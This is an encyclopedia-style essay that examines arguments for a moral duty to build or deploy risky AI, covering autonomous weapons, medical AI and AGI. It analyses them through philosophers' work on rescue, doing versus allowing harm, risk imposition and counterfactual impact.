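# Arguments that there is a moral duty to build risky AI

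## What arguments for a duty to build AI claim

A duty-to-build argument is an argument that some actor, such as a government, company or hospital, has a moral duty to create or deploy a risky capability. This goes further than the familiar defence that a technology's benefits justify its dangers, since someone can accept that defence and still choose not to build or deploy the technology. Such arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) come up in military policy, in medicine, and in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

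The military version of the argument concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel advising the US government, discussed these weapons while considering a draft report to Congress. Robert Work, the panel's vice chairman and a former deputy secretary of defense, said that they should make fewer mistakes in battle than humans do, and so reduce the casualties caused by misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

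In medicine, the argument is usually that delaying AI harms patients. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, responds to technology executives who had called for slower AI development. Newton cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans every year, and argues that a slowdown would let that toll continue. On this view, people who favor a pause give more weight to harms that may come someday than to harms that doctors can count now. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from different providers, and so has a commercial interest in how readily hospitals adopt new software.

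Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recently made such an argument about AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The same essay argues for slowing AI development down rather than stopping it.

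Work wants a hypothesis pursued, Newton objects to waiting, and Amodei names an outcome to prevent, but none of the three says outright that somebody must build a dangerous machine. Others are blunter. *Our Penicillin Moment*, an essay on medical AI, says "Our moral obligation is to choose action over delay." The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that if an AI is prevented from existing, the deaths it would have averted are "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage as an example of developers and investors presenting their work as an ethical obligation.

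### Permission, reason and duty

Philosophers distinguish three claims that are easily confused: that an actor may build something, that it has a reason to build it, and that it must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with the example of deciding whether to tell a joke. The fact that the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Each is a pro tanto reason, one that counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell it but does nothing wrong by not telling it.

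A pro tanto duty counts in favour of an act, but other duties can outweigh it. The idea goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the term "prima facie duty" for a feature that makes an act obligatory unless another duty conflicts with it. An all-things-considered duty is what one must do given everything relevant. For example, a hospital has a pro tanto duty to prevent deaths from sepsis, but whether it must install a particular AI warning system also depends on factors such as cost, false alarms, and what the same money would do on another ward.

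According to a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes as standard, an option is permissible when the reasons for it are not weaker than the reasons for any alternative, and obligatory when it is the only permissible option. Suppose reasons had numerical weights, and a developer's reasons weighed 100 for building now, 100 for building more slowly, and 60 for not building. Not building would be impermissible, but the developer would have no duty to build *now*, because the reasons for building slowly are equally strong. Establishing that duty would require showing that the reasons for building slowly weigh less than 100. So an argument that compares building only with not building cannot, by itself, establish a duty to build in any particular way or at any particular speed.

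A very strong moral reason to do something can fall short of a duty when doing it requires too great a sacrifice. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a bystander can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Saving the child would be admirable, but it seems permissible to stay outside.

What a person ought to do can be judged relative to all the facts or relative to what the person could know. In an example of Judith Thomson's, a person comes home and flips a light switch, which by an unforeseeable coincidence causes a flash that badly burns a neighbour. By the first standard, the person should have left the switch alone, but by the second, flipping it was fine. Philosophers disagree about which verdict matters more. Someone deciding whether to develop a weapon or an AGI can apply only the second standard, so the benefits and risks in these arguments are expected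 ones, meaning that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.

Medical ethics supplies the most careful published account of how a reason turns into a duty. Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark (2025), in *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays*, sort health technologies into those it would be wrong to implement, those a health service may implement or not as it chooses, and those it must implement. Ethical reviews, they think, look so hard for problems that they tend to overlook the last group. An "impermissible delay" happens when decision-makers hold back a technology that they are already obliged to use, perhaps while they wait for better evidence. Two claims support the idea:

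- To the extent that a technology benefits patients, there are moral reasons of proportionate strength to implement it.
- Where there are moral reasons to implement it, and no equally strong or stronger reasons against, there is an obligation to implement it.

Together these imply that a health service must implement a clinically beneficial technology unless there are sufficiently strong reasons not to. They call this the Ecumenical Principle because people with quite different moral theories could accept it. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait.

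With AGI, some writers instead put the burden of proof on proponents. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that most discussion of AGI ethics concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals consistent with human values, and so takes for granted that AGI is worth having. Whether anyone should build it at all is a prior question. The paper argues that because the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain, proponents have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they are not. This dispute is about whether building AGI is permissible, a question that comes before whether it is a duty. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Rosenqvist and colleagues shift the burden only after someone has shown that a technology can be expected to benefit patients.

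### Researching, building, deploying and using

"Build" also covers four stages, and a duty at one does not necessarily imply a duty at the next. Research means finding out whether a capability would work and how well. Building means producing a working system. Deployment means putting the system into service or releasing it to others. Use means deciding to rely on it in a given case, as when a radiologist consults it about a scan.

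Work's remark, read literally, is about research. A government could investigate whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes and then decide never to deploy them. The commission went further and advised the United States not to agree to a ban on developing or using them. Amodei's statement is about building AI and who builds it first. Newton is mostly talking about deployment. American regulators have cleared over 1,500 medical devices that use AI, and most are narrow tools, such as software that spots strokes on scans. Newton asks advocates of a slowdown to say so if they mean only frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems), and to write an exemption for medicine. Someone could accept all of Newton's claims about stroke detectors and still want AGI research to stop.

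The case Rosenqvist and colleagues examine in detail is even narrower. Digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-ray images from several angles, so that radiologists can see tumours that overlapping tissue would hide on an ordinary mammogram. Some clinics already own machines that can do this but use them only for ordinary mammograms. According to the argument, those clinics have a duty to switch the function on. A clinic without the equipment would also have to weigh the cost of buying it, and a firm deciding whether to invent such a machine faces a different decision.

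The law makes similar distinctions. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a physician could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing AI device if the device would, on the balance of probabilities, have avoided a misdiagnosis. But the court would ask whether the physician's decisions as a whole fell short of what one could reasonably expect in the circumstances, including the difficulty of getting such tools into a hospital. Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

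*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the history of obstetric forceps to support the view that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and it spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar device in the 1720s. The Chamberlens had researched, built and used the forceps but refused to share them. One can condemn that refusal without thinking that anybody had a duty to invent forceps.

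### The form the arguments share

With those distinctions in place, the weapons, medical and AGI cases fit a single pattern. "Build" here stands for whichever stage is at issue.

1. A grave harm is occurring or is coming.
2. The capability would prevent it.
3. Nothing else will prevent it as well unless this actor builds.
4. The risks of building are acceptable.
5. No safer option would do.
6. One must prevent grave harm when one can do so at acceptable cost.

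Therefore this actor must build.

If there is a grave harm and a capability that would prevent it (premises 1 and 2), somebody has a reason to build that capability. The moral principle in premise 6 makes this reason a pro tanto duty. Premise 3 assigns the duty to a particular actor. If another laboratory would prevent the harm just as well, this laboratory does not have to build, though someone may still have to. Premises 4 and 5 rule out considerations that could outweigh the duty. If the risks are unacceptable, building may be impermissible. If a safer option would also prevent the harm, building may be permissible, but it is not a duty because the safer option is permissible too.

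Premise 6 belongs to the tradition of thought about rescue, and its disputed part is "acceptable cost". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a modest version, in which people who can achieve something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. They acknowledge that advanced AI is expensive and laborious to create, but reply that what matters morally is the cost relative to the possible gain. Other philosophers hold that the absolute burden on the agent always counts. These costs to the builder are separate from the risks in premise 4, which fall largely on other people.

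The speakers quoted above state only some of the premises, and their allies supply others. In its final report of March 2021, the US commission advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons because any commitment from Russia or China "likely would be" empty, as reported in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). On medical risk, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* recommends that regulators compare new technologies with existing health care, including the harms it already does. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, comes close to stating premise 6 when it says that withholding AI that demonstrably saves lives violates the principle of promoting human well-being. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes not building as a choice that deprives humanity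 of benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, though he also calls building too fast "reckless".

| Premise | Autonomous weapons | Medical AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grave harm | Soldiers misidentify targets, and people die | Diagnostic error kills or disables hundreds of thousands a year | Authoritarian states may build AI first; curable diseases go uncured |
| 2. Capability prevents it | The weapons should make fewer mistakes than humans | AI tools catch sepsis and cancers earlier | Developers in democracies get there first, and AI speeds up medicine |
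| 3. This actor is needed | Rivals will not spare US forces or observe a ban | Present care goes on missing these cases until hospitals adopt the tools | With Anthropic in the field, overall risk is lower than without it |
| 4. Acceptable risk | Humans keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Regulators review the tools and clinicians supervise them | Careful developers can make the risks very small |
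| 5. No safer option | A treaty would be hard to enforce | Waiting leaves the present toll in place | A pause is infeasible and undesirable |
| 6. Duty to prevent harm | A "moral imperative" | Withholding what saves lives is wrong | "We must not allow" the worse outcome |

One variant in the AGI column does not mention states. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that actors with more benign intentions should not hold back too much on AGI, so that they can counterbalance projects by para-governmental and purely profit-seeking organizations. Premise 3 then requires a careful developer, one that would build the capability more safely, or use it better, than its likely rivals.

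### Impact, rivals and symmetry

Much of the disagreement over these arguments depends on three ideas. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and the baseline, which is what would happen if it did not. Amodei makes a claim about counterfactual impact when he says that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. The choice of baseline matters even in simpler cases. Rosenqvist and colleagues compare a new health technology with the one that clinics now use, since almost any device would seem like a large improvement over no treatment.

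The race assumption is that rivals will build the capability whatever this actor does, and that being first matters greatly. This assumption was part of the US commission's work from the start. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* describes the project as a drive to secure American leadership in a presumed competitive struggle with China and Russia. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on competing with those two countries "only serves to encourage arms races".

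A symmetric counter-obligation is either a duty to build that the same reasoning gives a rival, or a duty not to build that the reasoning supports equally well. A Chinese laboratory that sincerely believed it was the more careful developer could apply the six premises to itself and conclude that it must build too. Just Security, a site on law and national security, published a reply to Work's "moral imperative" that raises the opposite duty. The reply suggests there may instead be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target humans directly.

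## When the chance to save lives creates a duty to build

Premise 6, that one must prevent grave harm when one can do so at acceptable cost, owes much of its appeal to a single example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in would mean muddy clothes, and almost everyone agrees that the walker has to do it. Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used this case to argue that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief than they do. Singer's principle has a strong and a weak version:

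- Strong: if one can "prevent something bad from happening" without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", one ought to do it.
- Weak: if one can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant at all, one ought to do it.

Singer counts three things as a sacrifice of comparable importance: passing up an equally important good, doing something wrong in itself, or causing something else comparably bad to happen. So the principle doesn't require rescues that do comparable harm, and nobody can use it to show that a dangerous rescue is acceptable. A developer whose system might kill people must show that the risks are acceptable (premise 4) before appealing to the pond example.

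### How inventing differs from rescuing

Inventing a life-saving technology differs from wading into a pond to save a drowning child in at least four ways, one of which is that success is uncertain. A walker with one chance in ten of reaching the child should still try, because only clothes are at stake. Low odds matter more when the attempt costs billions, since the same money could do good elsewhere. Singer's own example of misplaced priorities was Britain, which had given £14.75 million to help refugees from East Bengal but had already sunk more than £275 million into developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Someone who took Singer seriously would ask whether the price of an AI laboratory could save more lives if spent on vaccines or clean water.

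The people saved are also statistical. A diagnostic tool might reduce deaths in a hospital without anyone knowing which patients it saved. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, compares two chemicals that each harm about five people in 1,000. One raises the rate of leukemia from 1% to 1.5%, and nobody can tell which cases it caused. The other causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. Societies spend much more per life on identifiable people, such as trapped miners, than on prevention. Hansson finds this hard to defend, since the suffering is the same, though one could argue that the miners have a right to help that no particular person has to a preventive measure. If Hansson's doubts are sound, a hospital that is slow to adopt a life-saving tool may be failing in its duty even though nobody can name the patients it failed.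 The people a new system would harm count just as much, and they are often statistical too.

The means of rescue also do not exist yet. The walker can wade in right away, but a company without a working system can only try to build one, so the most it can owe at that stage is an attempt. That attempt may take many people years of work, and other lines of research may turn out to be better.

Finally, wading into a pond endangers no one else. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which a driver is hurrying to the beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route fast enough is a narrow path, and someone walking on it cannot get out of the way. Most people believe the driver must not run over the walker, even though five people will then die instead of one.

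### Doing harm and allowing it

The usual explanation of that verdict is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is incomplete, because the driver who carries on also actively benefits five people. In their view, the explanation also needs the claim that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting others to the same extent.

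They extend the idea to cases involving chance by imagining a pair of enchanted dice. A below-average roll saves a life, any other roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar either way. On standard non-consequentialist views, which hold that outcomes are not all that matters morally, one should not roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing. Building an AI system that might either cure or kill people resembles rolling these dice, but the comparison is imperfect because a system might save thousands of people for each one it kills, and the people it endangers may be the same people it could save.

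In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) removes the distinction altogether by calling the prevention of life-saving AI "a form of murder". He bases this claim on the belief that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Fortune (2023) published a reply questioning whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and pointing out that AI could, just as theoretically, end lives.

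Murder ordinarily means killing someone intentionally and without justification. A company's decision not to build a medical AI does not fit this definition. The company fails to prevent deaths from diseases it did not cause. Foot called this "forbearing to prevent" a harm and classed it as a way of allowing harm.

A government that stops somebody else from building is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives several examples in which someone removes a protection from people in danger. In one, a firefighter places a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. The enemy has clearly killed the person who jumped. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away 10% of the man's income to save the people of a poor village. He phones to stop the donation, and seems only to have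 let the villagers die.

According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, removing a protection counts as allowing harm rather than doing it only if the person who removes the protection also provided it, and it either needs continued effort or has not yet started working. By this test, a company that shelves its own unfinished system allows deaths, while a saboteur who disables a hospital's working sepsis detector does harm. A government that halts an unfinished project falls between the two cases, because it did not provide the system but no patient depends on it yet.

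Matthew Hanser has a separate category, "preventing people from being saved", which fits the government's case better. Hanser thinks this is usually no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if the resources the victims need do not belong to the person who blocks the rescue. This gives Andreessen some support, because a ban stops other people from using their own money and skill to save lives. But a police officer who stops the jeep to protect the walker on the path prevents five people from being saved without murdering them. A government that slows a dangerous AI project is in a similar position, if the danger is real. If it blocked a harmless cancer detector to protect a favored company, the accusation of murder would be much closer to the truth. Andreessen's claim covers both cases, because it is about "any deceleration".

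Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can reply that these distinctions matter little morally. James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels concluded that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Jonathan Bennett explained that killing nevertheless seems worse because it is usually easy to avoid killing people and often hard to save them. On this view, a regulator who fails to approve a good medical device when it would take only a signature has little excuse.

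Defenders of the distinction have several answers. Shelly Kagan, who is himself a critic of it, points out that a factor can matter in general without making a difference in every pair of cases. Warren Quinn argued that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This can be true even if letting someone die without justification is just as bad as killing them without justification.

MacAskill and Mogensen challenge the distinction in another way. A trip to the supermarket slightly alters traffic, which changes when people conceive and therefore who will exist. Over the centuries, it will lead to many deaths and prevent many others. If causing deaths counts for more than preventing them, it seems that people should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk in advance, which a shopping trip does not.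 Building a system with a known chance of catastrophe does raise people's risk, so Unruh's reply allows the shopping trip but still makes the developer's act harder to justify.

The consequentialist view would allow Andreessen to call a needless delay as bad as killing, but it also counts the deaths AI causes equally with those it prevents. Suppose that a six-month delay would lead to the deaths of 10,000 patients but avert an expected 20,000 deaths from AI accidents. A consequentialist who considered only lives would conclude that the delay was obligatory. Someone who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm in order to condemn slowdowns therefore has to compare the deaths in each case, and cannot condemn every slowdown.

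### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

Quinn treats harm specially because a person would have no real say over their own body if others could injure or kill them whenever those others stood to gain more than the person would lose. Much the same worry applies to risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything) to surgery. Surgery is the easiest case to justify because the patient who runs the risk also receives the benefit, has heard roughly what the odds are, and can refuse.

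Driving is a harder case, because pedestrians have not agreed to the danger cars create. Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive. Nozick doubted that a believer in strict rights could ignore risks below some threshold, since in that tradition even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either because, as Hansson notes, each resident could veto the others' cars and coal fires, and society would come to a standstill.

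Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to have others put one's health or property at risk, and asks when other considerations override it. He tries out five rules, each meant to repair a fault in the one before. One may expose a person to a risk only if:

1. the benefits, to anybody at all, outweigh it;
2. the benefits to that person outweigh it;
3. rule 2 holds, or the person belongs to a group whose members run the same risk, and gains more from the arrangement than the risk takes away;
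4. the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage;
5. the risk is part of such a system, and the system is fair.

Rule 1 permits sacrificing one person for another's gain. Rule 2 would ban strangers from driving. Rule 3 allows driving, because a person who puts up with other people's cars may drive too, but it doesn't cover exchanges of different risks, as when someone lives near one factory and buys the products of another. Rule 4 covers these exchanges, but it would also permit a society in which a protected upper class profits from the lower class's dangerous jobs, as long as the lower class does slightly better than it would outside society. Hansson therefore provisionally settles on rule 5.

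Medical AI can often satisfy rule 5. The patients who might be harmed if the software misses a tumor also benefit when it finds one, and many of them can refuse its use. An autonomous weapon that spares its own side's soldiers satisfies the rule less easily, because civilians in another country may bear much of the risk and gain nothing.

A developer of AGI would expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death. Hansson's rule does not automatically forbid this, because it does not require each person's actual consent. The developer could argue that if AGI cured enough diseases, each person's overall chance of an early death would fall. But this would have to be true for a healthy young person in a country with few hospitals as well as for a dying patient in a rich one. The arrangement would also have to be fair, which is doubtful if a few shareholders receive most of the gains while everyone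 runs the same risk of dying. Drivers allow each other to impose similar risks, but few people could ever expose an AGI company to a comparable danger.

Ex ante contractualism is more favorable to the developer. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that one should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where the strength of a person's claim depends on what a policy is worth to them in advance, given the odds. If building AGI improved everybody's prospects, nobody would have a claim against it on this basis. But the paper rejects the theory, arguing that most non-consequentialists would find its implications very hard to accept and that contractualists should look at how people actually end up.

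The size of a possible disaster raises a further difficulty. Suppose one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, so someone who minimizes expected deaths must choose the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses this case to illustrate a common criticism of the expected-value approach, that it leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. Hansson explains why averages work well for something like seat belts. If 300 road deaths a year are expected in a region with compulsory belts and 400 without, accidents are common enough that the rule will reliably save about 100 people a year. Nuclear war and other major threats to human life do not average out in this way, and neither would an AI catastrophe on that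 scale. Probabilities still matter in such cases, but minimizing expected deaths no longer gives any assurance that fewer people will die.

The developer also could not make up for the harm afterwards. The philosopher Endörfer argues that when banning a highly beneficial activity would sacrifice too much, a requirement to compensate for its harms is likely to be an important part of a compromise. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* goes further and holds that it is wrong to risk more reparable harm than one could realistically repair. A company whose AI killed most of humanity could not compensate its victims at all, whereas a hospital can at least partly compensate a patient whose tumor its software missed.

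### Latitude in how to help

If a system passes these tests, building it is permissible, but it may still not be any particular company's duty. To get from "someone should prevent these deaths" to "this company must build this system", we have to settle who must act and by what means.

Ordinary morality leaves people a lot of choice on both points. Immanuel Kant called beneficence an imperfect duty, meaning roughly that we must make other people's well-being one of our aims, but have latitude in whom to help, how, and how much. This latitude makes practical sense because the world contains far more need than anyone could meet, and different people are good at meeting different parts of it. Most needs can also be met in several ways. A hospital that wants fewer diagnostic errors could hire more radiologists, have a second doctor read each scan, follow up test results more carefully, or buy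 AI software. A company that makes accounting programs does nothing wrong by leaving this work to others.

A company has no special reason to do the rescuing itself. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you have a single vial of medicine, which you could use to save one person or leave for someone else who would save five. You should clearly leave it. They conclude that reasons to benefit people oneself are no stronger than reasons to let others benefit them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should license its research to a safer or more capable one if that would do more good.

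Official guidance on AI also tends to leave room for choice. UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* encourages states to use effective AI systems to improve health and protect the right to life, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. This encouragement falls well short of obliging a company to invent such systems, and the 2025 paper starts from the same right to life when it examines AI as a threat to human existence.

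Singer would allow much less latitude. He thinks it is wrong, not just ungenerous, to buy fashionable clothes when the money could save someone from starving, and that people ought to be working full time to relieve such suffering. The duty holds even when others could help, so a walker must save the drowning child even if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. But Singer also accepts that people who give later need not give more than is still necessary, so it does matter whether others will actually meet the need. A stricter duty of beneficence also requires doing what helps most, so a company that accepted it might have to work on AI safety, or give its profits to a malaria charity, rather than build a more powerful model.

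The best reply in defense of a duty to build is that the freedom to choose whom to help, and when, depends on whether someone else could help instead. A lone walker who sees a child drowning in a pond cannot claim a right to help a different child another day, and the only doctor on an airplane cannot leave a passenger with a heart attack to a colleague. A clinic that has a machine capable of tomosynthesis but keeps that function switched off is in nearly the same position, since its patients may have nowhere else to go and it already has a special duty to care for them. If only one company really could prevent a large number of deaths, with little sacrifice and little risk to others, its refusal would be hard to defend.

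This reply is harder to use for AGI because people who argue for building it often say that rivals will build it anyway. If they are right, no company is the only one that can build AGI, though one might still be the only one that can build it safely. Even then, being the only possible rescuer makes the duty to help more pressing but gives the rescuer no greater right to endanger other people. In Foot's case, it would still be wrong for the driver to run over the walker even if no one else could reach the beach in time.

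## Counterfactual impact: what changes if one actor builds or refuses

Premise 3 of the duty-to-build argument is that nothing else will prevent the harm as well unless this actor builds. To test it, one has to compare two courses of events:

impact of building = value if the actor builds − value if the actor refuses

The second term, the baseline, includes what rivals build, what the actor does instead with its money and staff, and how other people respond to the refusal. If we forget the baseline, a builder's impact looks like everything its system does. This exaggerates both the good a laboratory can claim and the blame it deserves for harm that would have happened anyway, though philosophers have mostly discussed the blame.

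### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examines the excuse of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but argues, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover saw that the same reasoning would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always take work as a hired killer or a torturer. But it is hard to refute if one judges acts by their consequences.

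Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from a weaker excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes the contribution only seems small because the problem is so large. Saving one person from famine matters just as much when millions of others remain hungry. In other cases each contribution really is tiny, as when someone runs a heater during a power shortage and prolongs everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each has done a hundredth of it.

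To show what happens without the principle, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Similarly, if a hundred research groups each bring a dangerous AI system forward by three days, together they bring it forward by about ten months, and no group can dismiss its three days as nothing.

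Divisibility does not rebut the weapons scientist's argument, because the replacement would contribute just as much. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects another common reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of the act must include that an equally qualified person would take the job if this one refused. If everyone in *that* position accepted, the result would be the same as if they had all refused. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description avoids this problem, but then following the test could be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because no other country did.

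Glover also rejects an appeal to fairness. Lyons had compared voting to pushing a car uphill. If six people are enough and eight turn up, it still seems unfair for one to stand aside. Glover replies that someone who stops pushing makes the others push harder, but someone who stays home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, gives the natural response that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. A company that broke an agreed pause on AI development because its breach would change nothing would be relying on everyone else's restraint, and many people would call that unfair whether or not the breach did any damage.

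Glover does accept an appeal to side effects. Someone who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research that the other candidates might not have chosen. Taking the job makes the field somewhat more respectable among colleagues, while refusing it on principle slightly discredits the field. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who takes the job planning to work slowly will also have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life.

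Glover calls self-reinforcing side effects "spirals." When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Votes for a small party can build its support by persuading more people that it might win. It is hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but an actor who might start one can't assume that its choice makes no difference. A company that enters a field may attract investors and competitors, while a public refusal may make it easier for others to refuse.

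None of this guarantees that refusing is right. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. If the side effects are too weak, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse that refusing would make no difference, rather than look for an absolute prohibition. He ends the paper by suggesting, half jokingly, that it may sometimes be better not to publish this conclusion.

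### George and the more zealous chemist

Bernard Williams had described a very similar scientist two years earlier. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

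George's position is close to that of a careful AI developer, since he can slow down dangerous work by doing it himself. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would tell him to take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and also objects to the reasoning behind it. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent, including other people's acts, as for what they do themselves. Williams calls this negative responsibility and says it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

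People build their lives around certain commitments, and their actions are their own because they come from those commitments. Williams calls this integrity, and he means more by it than avoiding wrongdoing or guilt. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever another person's plans change the calculation, his decisions no longer come from what he cares about. He just does whatever has the best total result given everyone's projects, including the zealous chemist's.

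Williams thinks integrity can be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveler called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams thinks Jim probably should accept, though he finds this less obvious than a utilitarian would. He suggests it may matter that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or future victims. If so, people who justify building AGI by pointing to the deaths a worse developer might cause are closer to George's position than to Jim's.

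Glover's main reply is that the refusal can be self-regarding, because other people bear the consequences. A person can also examine a strong moral feeling and decide that it is mistaken without losing integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments might decide, after considering what they contribute to medicine, that the first reaction was exaggerated. Williams distrusts the side effects Glover relies on. He observes that people accept very doubtful predictions about character and precedent when these support the respectable answer, but would demand much better evidence for an unconventional one. That criticism applies equally to an AI company that predicts it will greatly influence its competitors.

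MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, narrows the objection. He grants that Williams may be right about George, but says that integrity counts against a job only if the job conflicts with a deep commitment that does not rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. On this view, an engineer who has no objection to AGI has no integrity-based reason to refuse the job. One who does object might decide, as Engels did, that the job serves the deeper commitment.

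A duty-to-build argument has to show that George would do wrong by turning the job down. Many people who would forgive him for accepting would hesitate to say that refusing would be wrong. Williams's argument explains why, because it is a stronger objection to requiring George to accept than to permitting him to.

### When each builder could blame the other

Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit based this view mainly on intuitions about cases like this one.

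Parfit later withdrew the claim. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He argued that what people ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe, so we should judge each act by its expected results. A shooter who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think that the shot will kill. If the two planned it together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. In both cases, the wrong lies in an individual act. This leaves the case in which they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit considers their motives in that case and thinks they might still deserve blame.

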